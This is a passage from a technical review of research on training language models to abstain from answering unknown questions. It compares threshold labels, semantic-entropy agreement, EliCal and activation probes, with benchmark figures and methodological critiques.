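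| Threshold in the prompt | 27.36 | 48.55 | 75.91 | 72.30 |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 54.95 | 54.95 | 75.35 |

On TriviaQA, direct preference optimisation raised the share of correct answers by almost eleven points compared with supervised fine-tuning and lowered the share of justified abstentions by between seven and eight, so the truthful rate rose. On Natural Questions, where the model knows less, the same readiness to answer lowered the truthful rate by more than three points. A model that always abstained would score 75.35 percent on Natural Questions, more than any of the trained models did, so a higher truthful rate there can just mean that a model answers less.

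Abstaining on questions about made-up entities was much easier. On 8,857 such questions, the model abstained 91.7 percent of the time with the prompt alone and 98.0 percent after supervised fine-tuning.

The supervised model answered 28.57 percent of the TriviaQA questions correctly and 6.00 percent wrongly, so it was right on 83 percent of those it answered. Its labels made sense only for an L of 9 or more. At L = 9 the model scores 28.57 − 54.00, or about −25 points per hundred questions, so it would have done better to abstain on all of them. By the break-even rule, it comes out ahead only if L is below about 4.8. The larger Llama-2-70b-chat did somewhat better after the same kind of training, with 57.78 percent correct and 8.66 percent wrong, but its limit is still only about 6.7. A model trained on strict labels can still answer too often, because it has to predict which label a new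 question would have received, and it often gets this wrong.

### One model for several thresholds

The "threshold in the prompt" row comes from a method that Cheng and colleagues adapted from hindsight instruction relabelling, a technique that turns feedback into instructions. They labelled the training questions ten times, with thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0, and preceded each question with a sentence giving the model's "knowledge expression confidence level". This level was 1.1 minus the threshold, so level 0.1 went with the labels that required ten correct answers out of ten, and level 1.0 with those that required only one. An eleventh set, at level 0, contained only abstentions.

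After training, a user can make the model more or less cautious by changing the threshold. At every threshold, its truthful rate was higher than that of a model fine-tuned for that threshold alone. The comparison is not well controlled, since the combined model was trained on far more examples and with a different learning rate, batch size and number of epochs.

The combined data also keep information that a single threshold discards. If the model answers a question correctly in four of ten attempts, the data pair that question with an answer at the four lowest thresholds and an abstention at the other six, so the model can learn roughly how reliable it is on that question.

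The levels are less convenient than the stated penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed. A user who thinks a mistake is nine times as bad as a correct answer is good has to convert L = 9 into a threshold of 0.9 and then into level 0.2. But stating the penalty doesn't guarantee that a model will adjust to it. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), which trains models to follow such targets, notes that an earlier method failed to teach models distinct behaviour for different targets.

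### Targets that keep the proportion

Yang and colleagues tested two alternatives to the yes-or-no labels of their Absolute method. All three start from the same 8,000 TriviaQA questions and ten samples for each:

- **Absolute** gives a question one of the model's correct answers as its target if at least one sample was correct, and an abstention otherwise.
- **Confidence** uses the same labels but puts a statement of confidence before each answer. In one version this is a number, such as "I'm about 90% confident". In the other it is a phrase, from "I'm really not sure about this" to "I'm absolutely certain".
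- **Multisample** turns every sample into a training example. Correct samples stay as they are, and an abstention replaces each wrong one. If nine samples out of ten were correct, the model trains on nine answers and one abstention for the same question.

To score the results, they compared each model's replies before and after training. The prudence score covers questions that neither the initial model nor the trained model answered correctly, and is the share of these on which the trained model abstains. The over-conservativeness score is the share of questions the initial model got right on which the trained model abstains. The honesty score combines them:

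honesty = ½ (prudence + 1 − over-conservativeness).

A model that never abstains scores 50 percent, and so does one that always abstains. The results for LLaMA2-Chat-13B on TriviaQA, in percent, were:

| Method | Honesty | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 50.00 | 0 | 0 | 73.71 |
| Prompt only | 60.64 | 33.77 | 12.50 | 64.70 |
| Absolute | 68.88 | 47.70 | 9.94 | 71.30 |
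| Confidence, numbers | 74.37 | 61.11 | 12.38 | 69.80 |
| Confidence, phrases | 74.12 | 58.91 | 10.68 | 73.34 |
| Multisample | 75.91 | 67.72 | 15.89 | 68.88 |

There is a good theoretical reason to expect graded targets to help. Let s be the share of a question's training targets that are answers, and let q be the probability that the model answers rather than abstains. Ignoring the wording of the replies, the training loss for that question is

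−s log q − (1 − s) log(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = s. With Multisample, s is the expected accuracy measured from the samples, so training pushes the model towards answering 20 percent of the time on a question it got right twice and 90 percent of the time on one it got right nine times. Under Absolute, s is 1 for both questions, and the training data treat them as equally well known.

Graded targets also make sampling error less damaging. One lucky sample out of ten turns the target from an abstention into an answer under Absolute, but changes only one target in ten under Multisample.

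The honesty score favours Multisample over Absolute, though. The initial model got about 74 percent of the questions right. Because the score weights prudence and over-conservativeness equally, each question the model got wrong counts about 2.8 times as much as one it got right. The score therefore rewards abstaining when the chance of being right is below roughly 0.74, which corresponds to an L of about 2.8. Absolute trained the model to answer at a threshold of 0.1. A Multisample model tested with greedy decoding should abstain when the chance of being right falls below about 0.5, because abstention is then the more likely reply. This higher effective threshold may explain some of Multisample's seven-point lead, and a comparison with Absolute at a threshold near 0.5 would be fairer. Multisample also trained on ten times as many examples, with at least as large a share of abstentions.

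The Confidence results are better evidence that the proportions themselves help, because the method uses the same questions and the same known/unknown labels as Absolute. Yang and colleagues also tested the models on 1,000 questions about who wrote scientific papers from 2023, which the models couldn't know, and on 1,000 easy questions that the initial model had answered correctly. Absolute abstained on 34.2 percent of the impossible questions and 8.0 percent of the easy ones, while Confidence with numbers abstained on 87.3 percent and 5.1 percent. Raising a threshold would normally increase both figures, but here abstentions rose on the impossible questions and fell on the easy ones. However, the researchers didn't check whether answers marked "90%" were right 90 percent of the time, so this doesn't show that users can trust the stated numbers.

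The problem with the low threshold is clearer on multiple-choice questions. A model that guesses at random among four options will get at least one of ten independent samples right 94 percent of the time, so the one-in-ten rule labels almost every question as known. Without multiple-choice training examples, the phrase version of Confidence had an honesty score of 50.79 on MMLU. Adding 284 MMLU questions to the training data raised it to 54.67. The same addition raised Multisample's score from 52.69 to 67.17, presumably because Multisample turns each wrong guess into an abstention. But Multisample then abstained on 45 percent of the MMLU questions that the initial model had got right, and its accuracy fell to 34 percent.

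### Does a high threshold make a model more truthful?

Cheng and colleagues repeated supervised fine-tuning with thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0. As the threshold rose, the model gave fewer correct answers and more justified abstentions, and its truthful rate went up. They concluded that a high threshold helps a model distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't.

The truthful rate can't establish this, because the threshold also determines the labels on the test questions. For example, a model might answer 30 of a hundred questions correctly, answer 10 wrongly and abstain on 60. Of those 60, the initial model might have got 25 wrong in all ten samples, 20 right in only some samples and 15 right in all ten. The one-in-ten rule then counts 25 abstentions as justified, for a truthful rate of 55 percent, while the ten-out-of-ten rule counts 45 as justified, for a rate of 75 percent on the same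 replies. Raising the threshold on the test labels can never lower the truthful rate of a fixed set of replies, because correct answers count either way and abstentions can only move from unjustified to justified.

A higher threshold also puts more "I don't know" examples into the training data. Cheng's group noticed that the model abstained more often as the share of these examples increased. A model could learn to abstain more from the proportions alone, without getting any better at telling which questions it can answer.

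A high threshold didn't consistently do better, even by the researchers' own measure, the truthful rate. With the ordinary loss for direct preference optimisation, the rate was 74.28 percent at a threshold of 0.5 and 66.14 percent at 1.0. The model trained at 1.0 sometimes failed to reproduce the fixed abstention sentence that the grader looked for. After the researchers added a small amount of supervised loss to fix this, the rates were 72.39 percent at 0.5 and 77.89 percent at 1.0.

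In Yang and colleagues' threshold test, the test labels did not change with the threshold, because the scores depend on a single greedy answer from the initial model. When they raised the threshold for Absolute, prudence and over-conservativeness both increased. Both would be expected to increase in a more cautious model, so the increases don't by themselves show that the model became better at recognizing what it knows.

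*GRAIT* gets closer to isolating the threshold's effect. Its training data always contained four unknown questions for each known one, so the threshold couldn't change the share of abstentions. Its score doesn't use known/unknown labels and equals the share of correct answers minus L times the share of wrong ones, with L set so that the initial model scores zero. For LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on MMLU, L is about 2. Thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7 made little difference. But the method takes its known examples from the questions with the highest accuracy, and moving the threshold hardly changes which questions those are.

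Changing how the known examples were chosen had a much larger effect. With the proportions still fixed, the researchers took them from the top of the known set, at random or from the bottom. The trained models gave 50.4, 61.4 and 64.0 percent correct answers, and 6.9, 20.5 and 25.3 percent wrong ones. A strict standard for the known examples therefore does reduce errors, even when it adds no abstentions to the training data. Whether it makes a better model depends on L. Applying the break-even score to these percentages gives, in points per hundred questions:

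| Known examples used in training | L = 1/9 | L = 1 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 49.6 | 43.5 | −11.7 |
| Random | 59.1 | 40.9 | −123.1 |
| Lowest accuracy | 61.2 | 38.7 | −163.7 |
| Initial model, no abstention training | 63.1 | 33.7 | −231.1 |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the penalty for mistakes that the one-in-ten rule implies, it is best not to train the model to abstain. When mistakes and correct answers count equally, the model trained on the strict selection scores highest. At L = 9, that model loses far less than the others, but a user would still be better off with no answers.

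## Using agreement between answers when there is no answer key

The methods so far mostly compare a model's answers with a reference answer. Developers often have questions with no reference answer, such as those people type into a chatbot, but they can still ask the model each question several times and check whether its answers agree. If the model has stored the fact, most of its probability should be on one answer, so it should give that answer repeatedly. If it is guessing, the probability is spread over many plausible answers, so the answer it gives varies by chance.

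Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give the example of a model asked for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. It sometimes names the right mutation of the KRAS protein, G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. They call such errors confabulations, meaning wrong claims that are arbitrary because they change with the random seed. Agreement is an imperfect sign of knowledge, though, because questions with several correct answers also produce varied replies, and a model can repeat a false answer every time.

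### R-Tuning-U

Zhang and colleagues tested an unsupervised variant of their method, R-Tuning-U. They sampled ten answers to each training question at a temperature of 0.7 and computed the entropy of the answers,

u = −Σⱼ p(aⱼ | q) ln p(aⱼ | q),

where p(aⱼ | q) is the share of the ten samples that gave answer aⱼ to question q. For ten samples, some values are:

| Ten answers | Entropy |
|---|---|
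| All the same | 0 |
| Nine the same, one different | 0.33 |
| Five of one, five of another | 0.69 |
| Seven the same, three all different | 0.94 |
| All different | 2.30 |

Entropy doesn't track expected accuracy exactly. A model that gives the right answer in seven of ten samples and three different wrong answers in the rest has higher entropy than one that splits evenly between two answers, even though it is right more often.

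Zhang and colleagues then ranked the questions by entropy and marked the most uncertain half "I am unsure". Each label therefore depends on the other questions in the dataset. A question whose answers split nine to one is marked "unsure" if more than half of the questions have unanimous answers. Adding a thousand obscure questions would turn some "unsure" labels into "sure" without any change in the model. The share marked "unsure" also stays at half however much the model knows. If OpenLLaMA-3B did about as badly on the MMLU training questions as on the familiar test questions (21 percent right), at least 29 in every hundred were marked "sure" although its usual answer was wrong.

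Even so, R-Tuning-U had higher average precision than R-Tuning, the version with answer-key labels, in eight of twelve comparisons. It scored higher in all six on ParaRel, by 0.1 to 3.6 points, but in only two of six on MMLU, where it scored as much as 4.8 points lower. The comparison somewhat favors R-Tuning-U, which used ten answers per question while R-Tuning graded only one. R-Tuning-U sets the sure/unsure label without an answer key, but every training target still includes the reference answer.

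### Counting meanings instead of strings

R-Tuning-U counts "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" as two answers. That matters little when answers are a word or two long, but with whole sentences a model can look uncertain when only its phrasing varies. Semantic entropy, the measure that Farquhar and colleagues use, groups the answers by meaning first:

1. Sample several answers to the question. They used ten, at a temperature of 1.
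2. Have a language model judge whether one answer entails another, given the question. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other.
3. Compute the entropy over the groups instead of the strings. The full version weights each group by the probabilities of its answers, and a simpler version just counts them.

Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy and 0.687 for a classifier trained on graded answers. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The classifier did worse when the test questions came from a different dataset than its training questions.

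The grouping step also makes mistakes. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the method put the two answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues, 2024) used semantic entropy to build abstention data for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The data came from 2,000 training questions from each of four datasets, including TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For each question, the model wrote one answer at a temperature of 0.1 and ten more at 1.0. If the semantic entropy of the ten answers was above a threshold, the target was "I don't know the answer." Otherwise, the target was the model's low-temperature answer, so the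 targets didn't use the reference answers either.

They tried nine entropy thresholds from 0.25 to 2.25. With ten samples, one answer that differs from the other nine gives an entropy of 0.33, so the lowest threshold means abstaining on any disagreement. The highest means abstaining only if all ten answers differ, because one matching pair lowers the entropy to 2.16. They chose the threshold using 500 validation questions per dataset with reference answers, so the method still needs an answer key, though for far fewer questions.

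Their score, the accuracy-engagement distance, measures how far a model is from answering everything correctly. With I wrong and C correct answers to D questions, it is

√((I² + (D − C)²) / 2D²).

Lower is better, and a model that always abstains scores 0.71. The averages were:

| Test | Semantic entropy, Llama-3-70B judging meaning | Semantic entropy, DeBERTa judging meaning | Answer key (R-Tuning) | Exact strings (R-Tuning-U) | No fine-tuning |
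|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, same dataset | 0.364 | 0.411 | 0.399 | 0.521 | 0.380 |
| Short answers, same dataset | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.469 | 0.438 | 0.467 |
| Sentences, new dataset | 0.406 | 0.432 | 0.438 | 0.541 | 0.425 |
| Short answers, new dataset | 0.473 | 0.482 | 0.508 | 0.485 | 0.525 |

The paper's headline reduction of up to 30.1 percent is relative to R-Tuning-U on sentences, where counting exact strings was bound to do badly. Relative to answer-key labels, the reduction is about 9 percent on the same dataset and about 7 percent on new ones.

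Even that result probably makes semantic entropy look better than it is. Tjandra and colleagues picked its threshold on the same validation questions that supply the "same dataset" scores, while the answer-key labels came from a single graded answer with nothing to tune. The grader was Llama-3-8B-Instruct itself, which may have added errors. The comparison did not include answer-key labels based on ten samples and a tuned threshold. The result for sentences also depends on using a 70-billion-parameter model to compare meanings. With DeBERTa, a much smaller model, semantic entropy did slightly worse than the answer key on the same dataset.

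The gains over no fine-tuning are also modest, and on some datasets the original model scored best. This may be partly because the score never penalizes a wrong answer more than it rewards a correct one (L is at most 1 in the break-even rule), so it gives little reward for caution.

### When the model repeats a false answer

Agreement measures how consistently a model gives the same answer, and a model can consistently give a false one. Farquhar acknowledged this in a news release from the University of Oxford (2024): "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." In training data, the consequence is worse than a missed abstention, because Tjandra and colleagues' procedure makes the repeated false answer the target and trains the model to give it.

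Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested self-consistent errors separately in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They counted an error as self-consistent if the model's greedy answer was wrong and fifteen samples at a temperature of 0.5 all meant the same thing as that answer. Across four models and two datasets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for separating correct answers from errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for separating them from self-consistent errors. Scores below 0.5 make sense because, by definition, the samples agreed for every self-consistent error, but they didn't agree for every correct answer.

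They also counted errors in models from 1 to 72 billion parameters. Errors that varied became much rarer as models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Checking for agreement therefore misses a larger share of a larger model's mistakes. But the larger model also gives more correct answers, so if the number of self-consistent errors stays level, they make up a smaller share of the questions labelled known.

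How often is confident agreement wrong? Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which participants in a graduate computer science course sampled 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, the results were:

| Model | Results with at least 80% agreement | Majority answer wrong among these | Majority answer wrong overall |
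|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 59% | 28% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 52% |

For GPT-4.1, the error rate was only about four percentage points lower when at least 40 of 50 answers agreed than it was overall. Its answers agreed more often than the mini model's but were no more accurate. Some of the agreement came from a preference for options in certain positions, which can't happen with open questions. These are also hard reasoning problems, and the participants wrote their own prompts, so we shouldn't expect half of the unanimous answers to TriviaQA questions to be wrong. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026), which reuses Ding's data, reports an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.85 for agreement.

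How well agreement between answers works depends heavily on the subject matter. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on the popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA.

A model can repeat an error even when it knows the right answer. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) started from TriviaQA and Natural Questions items that a model consistently answered correctly, then looked for equivalent prompts that led it to a wrong answer. The model was wrong with high certainty, despite having the knowledge, in 9 to 43 percent of cases. Labeling such a question "known" because the model's answers agree would be defensible, but a training target taken from its reply would still be false.

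Reasoning before answering seems to make wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, keeping the weights the same. The chance that two wrong answers to the same question match rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.65 to 0.77 for the 8-billion-parameter model on GPQA Diamond. But the share of questions with fewer than half of the answers correct also fell with reasoning, from 37 to 14 percent on average, so the total number of repeated errors could rise or fall.

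Abstentions cause a different kind of false agreement. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model that consistently replies "I don't know" has the same low entropy as one that consistently gives a correct answer. This is harmless if the model's own reply becomes the target, because the target is then an abstention. But in R-Tuning-U, the target would be the reference answer followed by "I am sure", even though the model had abstained. If a model already abstains often, as Llama 3.1 does, labellers should remove abstentions before measuring agreement.

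### EliCal: agreement first, then a few graded answers

*Annotation-Efficient Honesty Alignment via Confidence Elicitation and Calibration* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, ICLR 2026) uses agreement for most of the training and an answer key for a small part of it. The 2025 version, titled *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, describes the method, EliCal (short for "elicitation-then-calibration"). EliCal trains a model to output a confidence score after reading a question and before writing an answer. The training leaves the original weights unchanged and adjusts only some small added matrices and a final layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of the question into the score.

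In the first stage, the model writes one greedy answer and twenty sampled ones to each question. The target score is the share of samples that mean the same as the greedy answer. This stage needs no reference answers, so it can use as many questions as the developer's compute allows. In the second stage, training continues on a small set of questions with reference answers, and the target becomes the expected accuracy over the same twenty samples. Both stages minimise the squared difference between the score and the target.

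Suppose a model gives the same false answer eighteen times out of twenty and the correct answer twice. The first stage trains it to give a score of 0.9 for that question. If the question is also in the graded set, the second stage trains it to give 0.1 instead.

To test this, Ni and colleagues built HonestyBench from ten existing question datasets. Five of them supply 567,647 training questions and 37,904 test questions, and the other five supply 32,805 test questions from datasets the model never trained on. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, judged both agreement and correctness. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the AUROC scores, multiplied by 100, were:

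| Source of the confidence score | Graded training questions | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | Average, training datasets | Average, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among 20 samples | 0 | 90.20 | 55.40 | 73.62 | 70.20 |
| First stage only | 0 | 86.23 | 54.36 | 71.19 | 69.66 |
| Second stage only | 1,000 | 68.75 | 76.17 | 73.41 | 77.32 |
| EliCal, both stages | 1,000 | 87.51 | 82.05 | 84.36 | 84.47 |
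| Second stage only | 567,647 | 88.96 | 83.97 | 86.20 | 85.75 |

With 1,000 graded questions, under 0.2 percent of the total, EliCal's AUROC came within two points of that of the model trained with every question graded. Ni and colleagues describe this as about 98 percent of full performance, which is a little generous because random guessing already scores 50. Measured from 50, EliCal achieved about 95 percent of the fully graded model's improvement. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it scored 79.54 against 83.28, or about 89 percent of that improvement.

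The first stage also works with rough labels. When the researchers cut the samples per question from twenty to two, the AUROC of measured agreement fell from 73.62 to 68.04, but EliCal's score didn't drop (84.41). Each two-sample label is very noisy, but the noise mostly averages out across half a million questions. Using fewer samples saves computation, since twenty for each training question come to more than eleven million answers.

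On TriviaQA, agreement alone beat even the model trained on every grade, probably because the sampled answers are direct evidence about the question, while the trained model has to predict from the question alone. A labeller who has already sampled the answers would do better there to use their agreement directly. On 2WikiMultihopQA, where a question requires combining several facts, agreement was barely better than chance, and more unlabelled questions wouldn't have helped. A developer needs graded answers to tell which of these situations applies.

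The graded set helps with repeated errors by teaching the model which kinds of questions they tend to occur on. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 0.28 with agreement alone to 0.05 with EliCal. But a thousand graded questions can't cover every misconception. If a model has one false belief about an otherwise familiar subject, the wording of the question may not distinguish it from questions the model gets right, and EliCal would probably give it a high score. Ni and colleagues don't report results for repeated errors separately, so we don't know how many EliCal catches.

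EliCal outputs a score rather than an "I don't know", so a developer still needs a threshold to turn it into abstention data. Ni and colleagues chose theirs using graded answers to a fifth of each test set. As a simpler check, a developer could also grade a random sample of the questions whose answers all agreed. If 20 out of 200 were wrong, about 10 percent of the unanimous "known" labels would be false, with a standard error of two percentage points. This check estimates how many labels are false but doesn't identify the false ones outside the sample.

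## Reading knowledge from the model's internal states

EliCal takes its confidence score from the model's internal state at the end of a question, before the model answers. If that state predicts whether the answer will be right, a developer can label a new question by having the model read it once, instead of sampling ten or twenty answers. The developer might also be able to use the internal state to detect some of the false answers that a model repeats every time, which can't be detected by checking whether sampled answers agree.

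### How to build a probe

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Later layers and later tokens build on these numbers, so an activation can hold information that never reaches the reply. A probe is a small classifier that tries to extract one piece of it, here whether the model's answer is correct:

1. Put some questions to the initial model and grade its answers against an answer key.
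2. For each question, record the activation x at a chosen layer and token, usually the last token of the question or of the answer.
3. Fit a logistic regression. This finds weights w and a constant b such that σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), is close to 1 for correct answers and close to 0 for wrong ones.
4. Repeat this for other layers and keep the layer that works best on held-out questions.
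5. Run the model on new questions and use the probe's output as the confidence, or label a question known if the output reaches a threshold.

The language model's weights don't change. Step 1 still needs an answer key, so a probe extends graded labels to new questions but doesn't remove the need for grading.

What a probe can learn depends on which token's activation it reads. A model processes text from left to right, so the activation at the end of the question contains no information about which answer will later be randomly sampled. At best, a probe there estimates the model's expected accuracy on the question, which is what a known/unknown label needs, but it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. A probe at the end of the answer can judge that answer, but the model has to write it first, and the score applies only to that answer.

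### Training a model to predict its own success

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question at a temperature of 1 and added the question to the training data once per answer, so a question with 20 right answers appeared 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". As with Yang and colleagues' Multisample, the loss is lowest when the prediction equals the expected accuracy.

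Their predictor was more than a probe. They added an output layer that reads the state at the last token, then fine-tuned the whole model along with it. For the largest model, the AUROC was:

| Test questions | Trained on TriviaQA only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| LAMBADA (supplying the last word of a passage) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
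| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The predicted probabilities also matched how often the model was right on TriviaQA, but they often didn't on the other tasks, even where the ranking was good. On LAMBADA, the predictor trained on trivia gave low scores to nearly everything, so a threshold of 0.5 chosen on trivia would have labelled almost the whole dataset unknown. A developer who uses a predictor on a new kind of question therefore has to reset the threshold using graded answers to questions of that kind.

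### What each position reveals

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained linear probes at many positions in four models with seven or eight billion parameters. They let the models answer in full sentences, and had a language model find the words that carried the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The AUROC for detecting errors, for the chat versions of two models, was:

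| Signal | Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | Mistral-7B, maths | Llama-3-8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No probe: lowest output score among the answer's tokens | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Probe at the last token of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

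The best place to read the model's internal states is at the exact answer. For trivia, reading at the end of the question is only six to nine points worse, and the model doesn't have to generate anything. For mathematics the gap is 20 points or more, presumably because the model does much of the work while writing. The position can matter less with other answer formats. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026), which uses a probe to select training data, found neither the end of the question nor the end of the answer consistently better.

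Orgad's group also tested each probe on the datasets it wasn't trained on. Most still beat chance, but they rarely beat the model's own output scores, which need no training. The exceptions were mostly between tasks that need similar skills, such as TriviaQA and questions about film roles. Probes trained on TriviaQA also transferred somewhat to mathematics, which the researchers couldn't explain. A probe trained on trivia is therefore reasonable for labelling more trivia, but a developer needs graded answers to another kind of question to find out whether the probe works on it.

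There is only weak evidence that probes can catch repeated errors. The researchers sampled 30 answers per TriviaQA question and trained further probes to recognise patterns in them. The probes' AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that drew many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions that drew the same wrong answer at least half the time. The test compared each pattern with all the others, so it doesn't directly measure how well a probe separates a repeated error from a correct answer.

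In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) estimated how much a model knows about a subject before it reads any question about it. They took 3,472 subjects, with about five questions each, and had the model read only "This document describes" followed by the subject's name. Their probe, KEEN, averages the activations at the name's last token over three layers about three quarters of the way through the network, then predicts the share of questions about that subject that the model will answer correctly. On subjects absent from the probe's training set, its predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68 across six models.

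KEEN estimates how much a model knows about a subject overall, so it can't label individual questions. Gottesman and Geva note that it might estimate that a model is 55 percent truthful about Napoleon without showing whether the model can name the military academy he attended. If a model can answer half the questions about a subject, giving them all the same label mislabels half of them. The score is more useful for choosing which subjects to sample questions about.

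### How many graded answers a predictor needs

*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) reports that a thousand graded examples are enough to train a predictor that beats methods that need no training, such as asking the model for its confidence. The main training set was larger, with about 20,000 questions from 16 datasets. Each example contained a question and the model's greedy answer, so the predictor judged a proposed answer.

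The researchers compared a small neural network trained on the model's unchanged activations with a version that also trained small matrices added inside the model, a technique called LoRA. The unchanged activations were sufficient on multiple-choice MMLU, but good performance required LoRA when the model had to write its own answer. The researchers also had to penalise the trained model for drifting from the original's predictions. The penalty reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 29.9 percentage points to 10.8. It hardly changed the AUROC (70.2 and 71.6 percent), so it mainly affected whether a fixed confidence threshold would correspond to the accuracy it implies.

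A thousand examples may not be enough for every purpose. On familiar datasets, Ni and colleagues' predictor did no better than agreement between samples when trained on 1,000 graded questions alone, but far better when trained on the full set of graded questions. The number needed also depends on how varied the questions are. In *Inside-Out*, a linear probe for four narrow question types worked nearly as well with 1,000 training questions as with 2,000.

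### Answers a model ranks first but never gives

That probe was part of a study of hidden knowledge. The researchers, led by Zorik Gekhman, wanted to know whether models hold facts that their answers don't show, which first required a definition of knowledge that doesn't depend on one answer. They take a question q, a set A of correct answers (different wordings of the same thing) and a set W of plausible wrong ones. A scoring function S assigns a number to each answer. The model's knowledge of the fact, as measured by S, is the share of correct–wrong pairs that S puts in the right order:

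K = (1 / (|A|·|W|)) Σ 1[S(q, a) > S(q, w)],

where the sum runs over every a in A and w in W. If K = 1, every correct answer outranks every wrong one, and the researchers call the knowledge perfect.

An external score uses only the model's output probabilities. The three tested were the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model replies "correct" when asked to check the answer. The internal score came from a linear probe on the activation after the question and answer. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a clearly higher average K than the best external score.

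Researchers tested the chat versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each question has a single answer that is hard to guess. For each one, they collected the model's greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1, and had a larger model grade them. If the reference answer was not among these, they added it.

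A probe trained on ordinary graded data can score well by recognising the question without judging the answer, because most correct answers come from questions the model knows and most wrong ones from questions it doesn't. The researchers therefore trained their probe only on questions with a correct greedy answer, and paired that answer with a wrong one sampled at high temperature. Both answers in a pair share a question, so the probe has to learn to distinguish the answers themselves.

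The internal score gave a higher K than the external scores in all twelve combinations of model and question type. The relative gap averaged 40 percent, ranging from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. The best external score always came from asking the model to check the answer, which means that models recognise some answers they are unlikely to write.

All the sampled answers were wrong for 56 percent of the questions. In about one in six of these, or 9 percent of all questions, the probe still ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate. Counting only cases where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 0.01 lowers the 9 percent to 7.2 percent.

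In one example, the researchers asked Gemma which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also a BMW engine, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. It never wrote the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second, ahead of all four wrong answers.

The probe ranked the answers perfectly, but it gave "Volvo Buses" a score of only 0.465, and a developer who accepted answers at 0.5 or above would have rejected all of them. Labeling therefore requires a cut-off in addition to the ranking used to identify hidden knowledge.

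The probe isn't simply picking out likely answers, because it can rank first an answer that the model almost never gives. It could have learned to favour likely answers, since its correct training examples were greedy answers and its wrong ones came from high-temperature sampling. It is harder to rule out that the probe is responding to the form of the answers. The correct training examples all matched the dataset's wording exactly, and so does the reference answer that the researchers added. If the probe learned to favour tidy, standard names, some of the 9 percent would reflect that preference.

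For abstention data, "I don't know" is the sensible target for these questions as long as users get the model's ordinary answers. The chance that such an answer is correct is close to zero, so under the break-even rule the model should abstain at almost any penalty for mistakes.

There is also a case for the opposite label, because in Schulman's picture the harm comes from targets outside the model's graph of facts, and "Volvo Buses" appears to be inside it. Training on that answer might teach the model to retrieve the fact instead of inventing one. *Inside-Out* has no fine-tuning experiment that would settle this. It does report that using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 percent. Adding the reference answer to the candidates raised it to 32.0 percent, but a deployed system has no reference answer. A developer with an answer key could set such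 questions aside, let the model reason or try a different prompt, and relabel the ones it then gets right.

### Circuits for answering and abstaining

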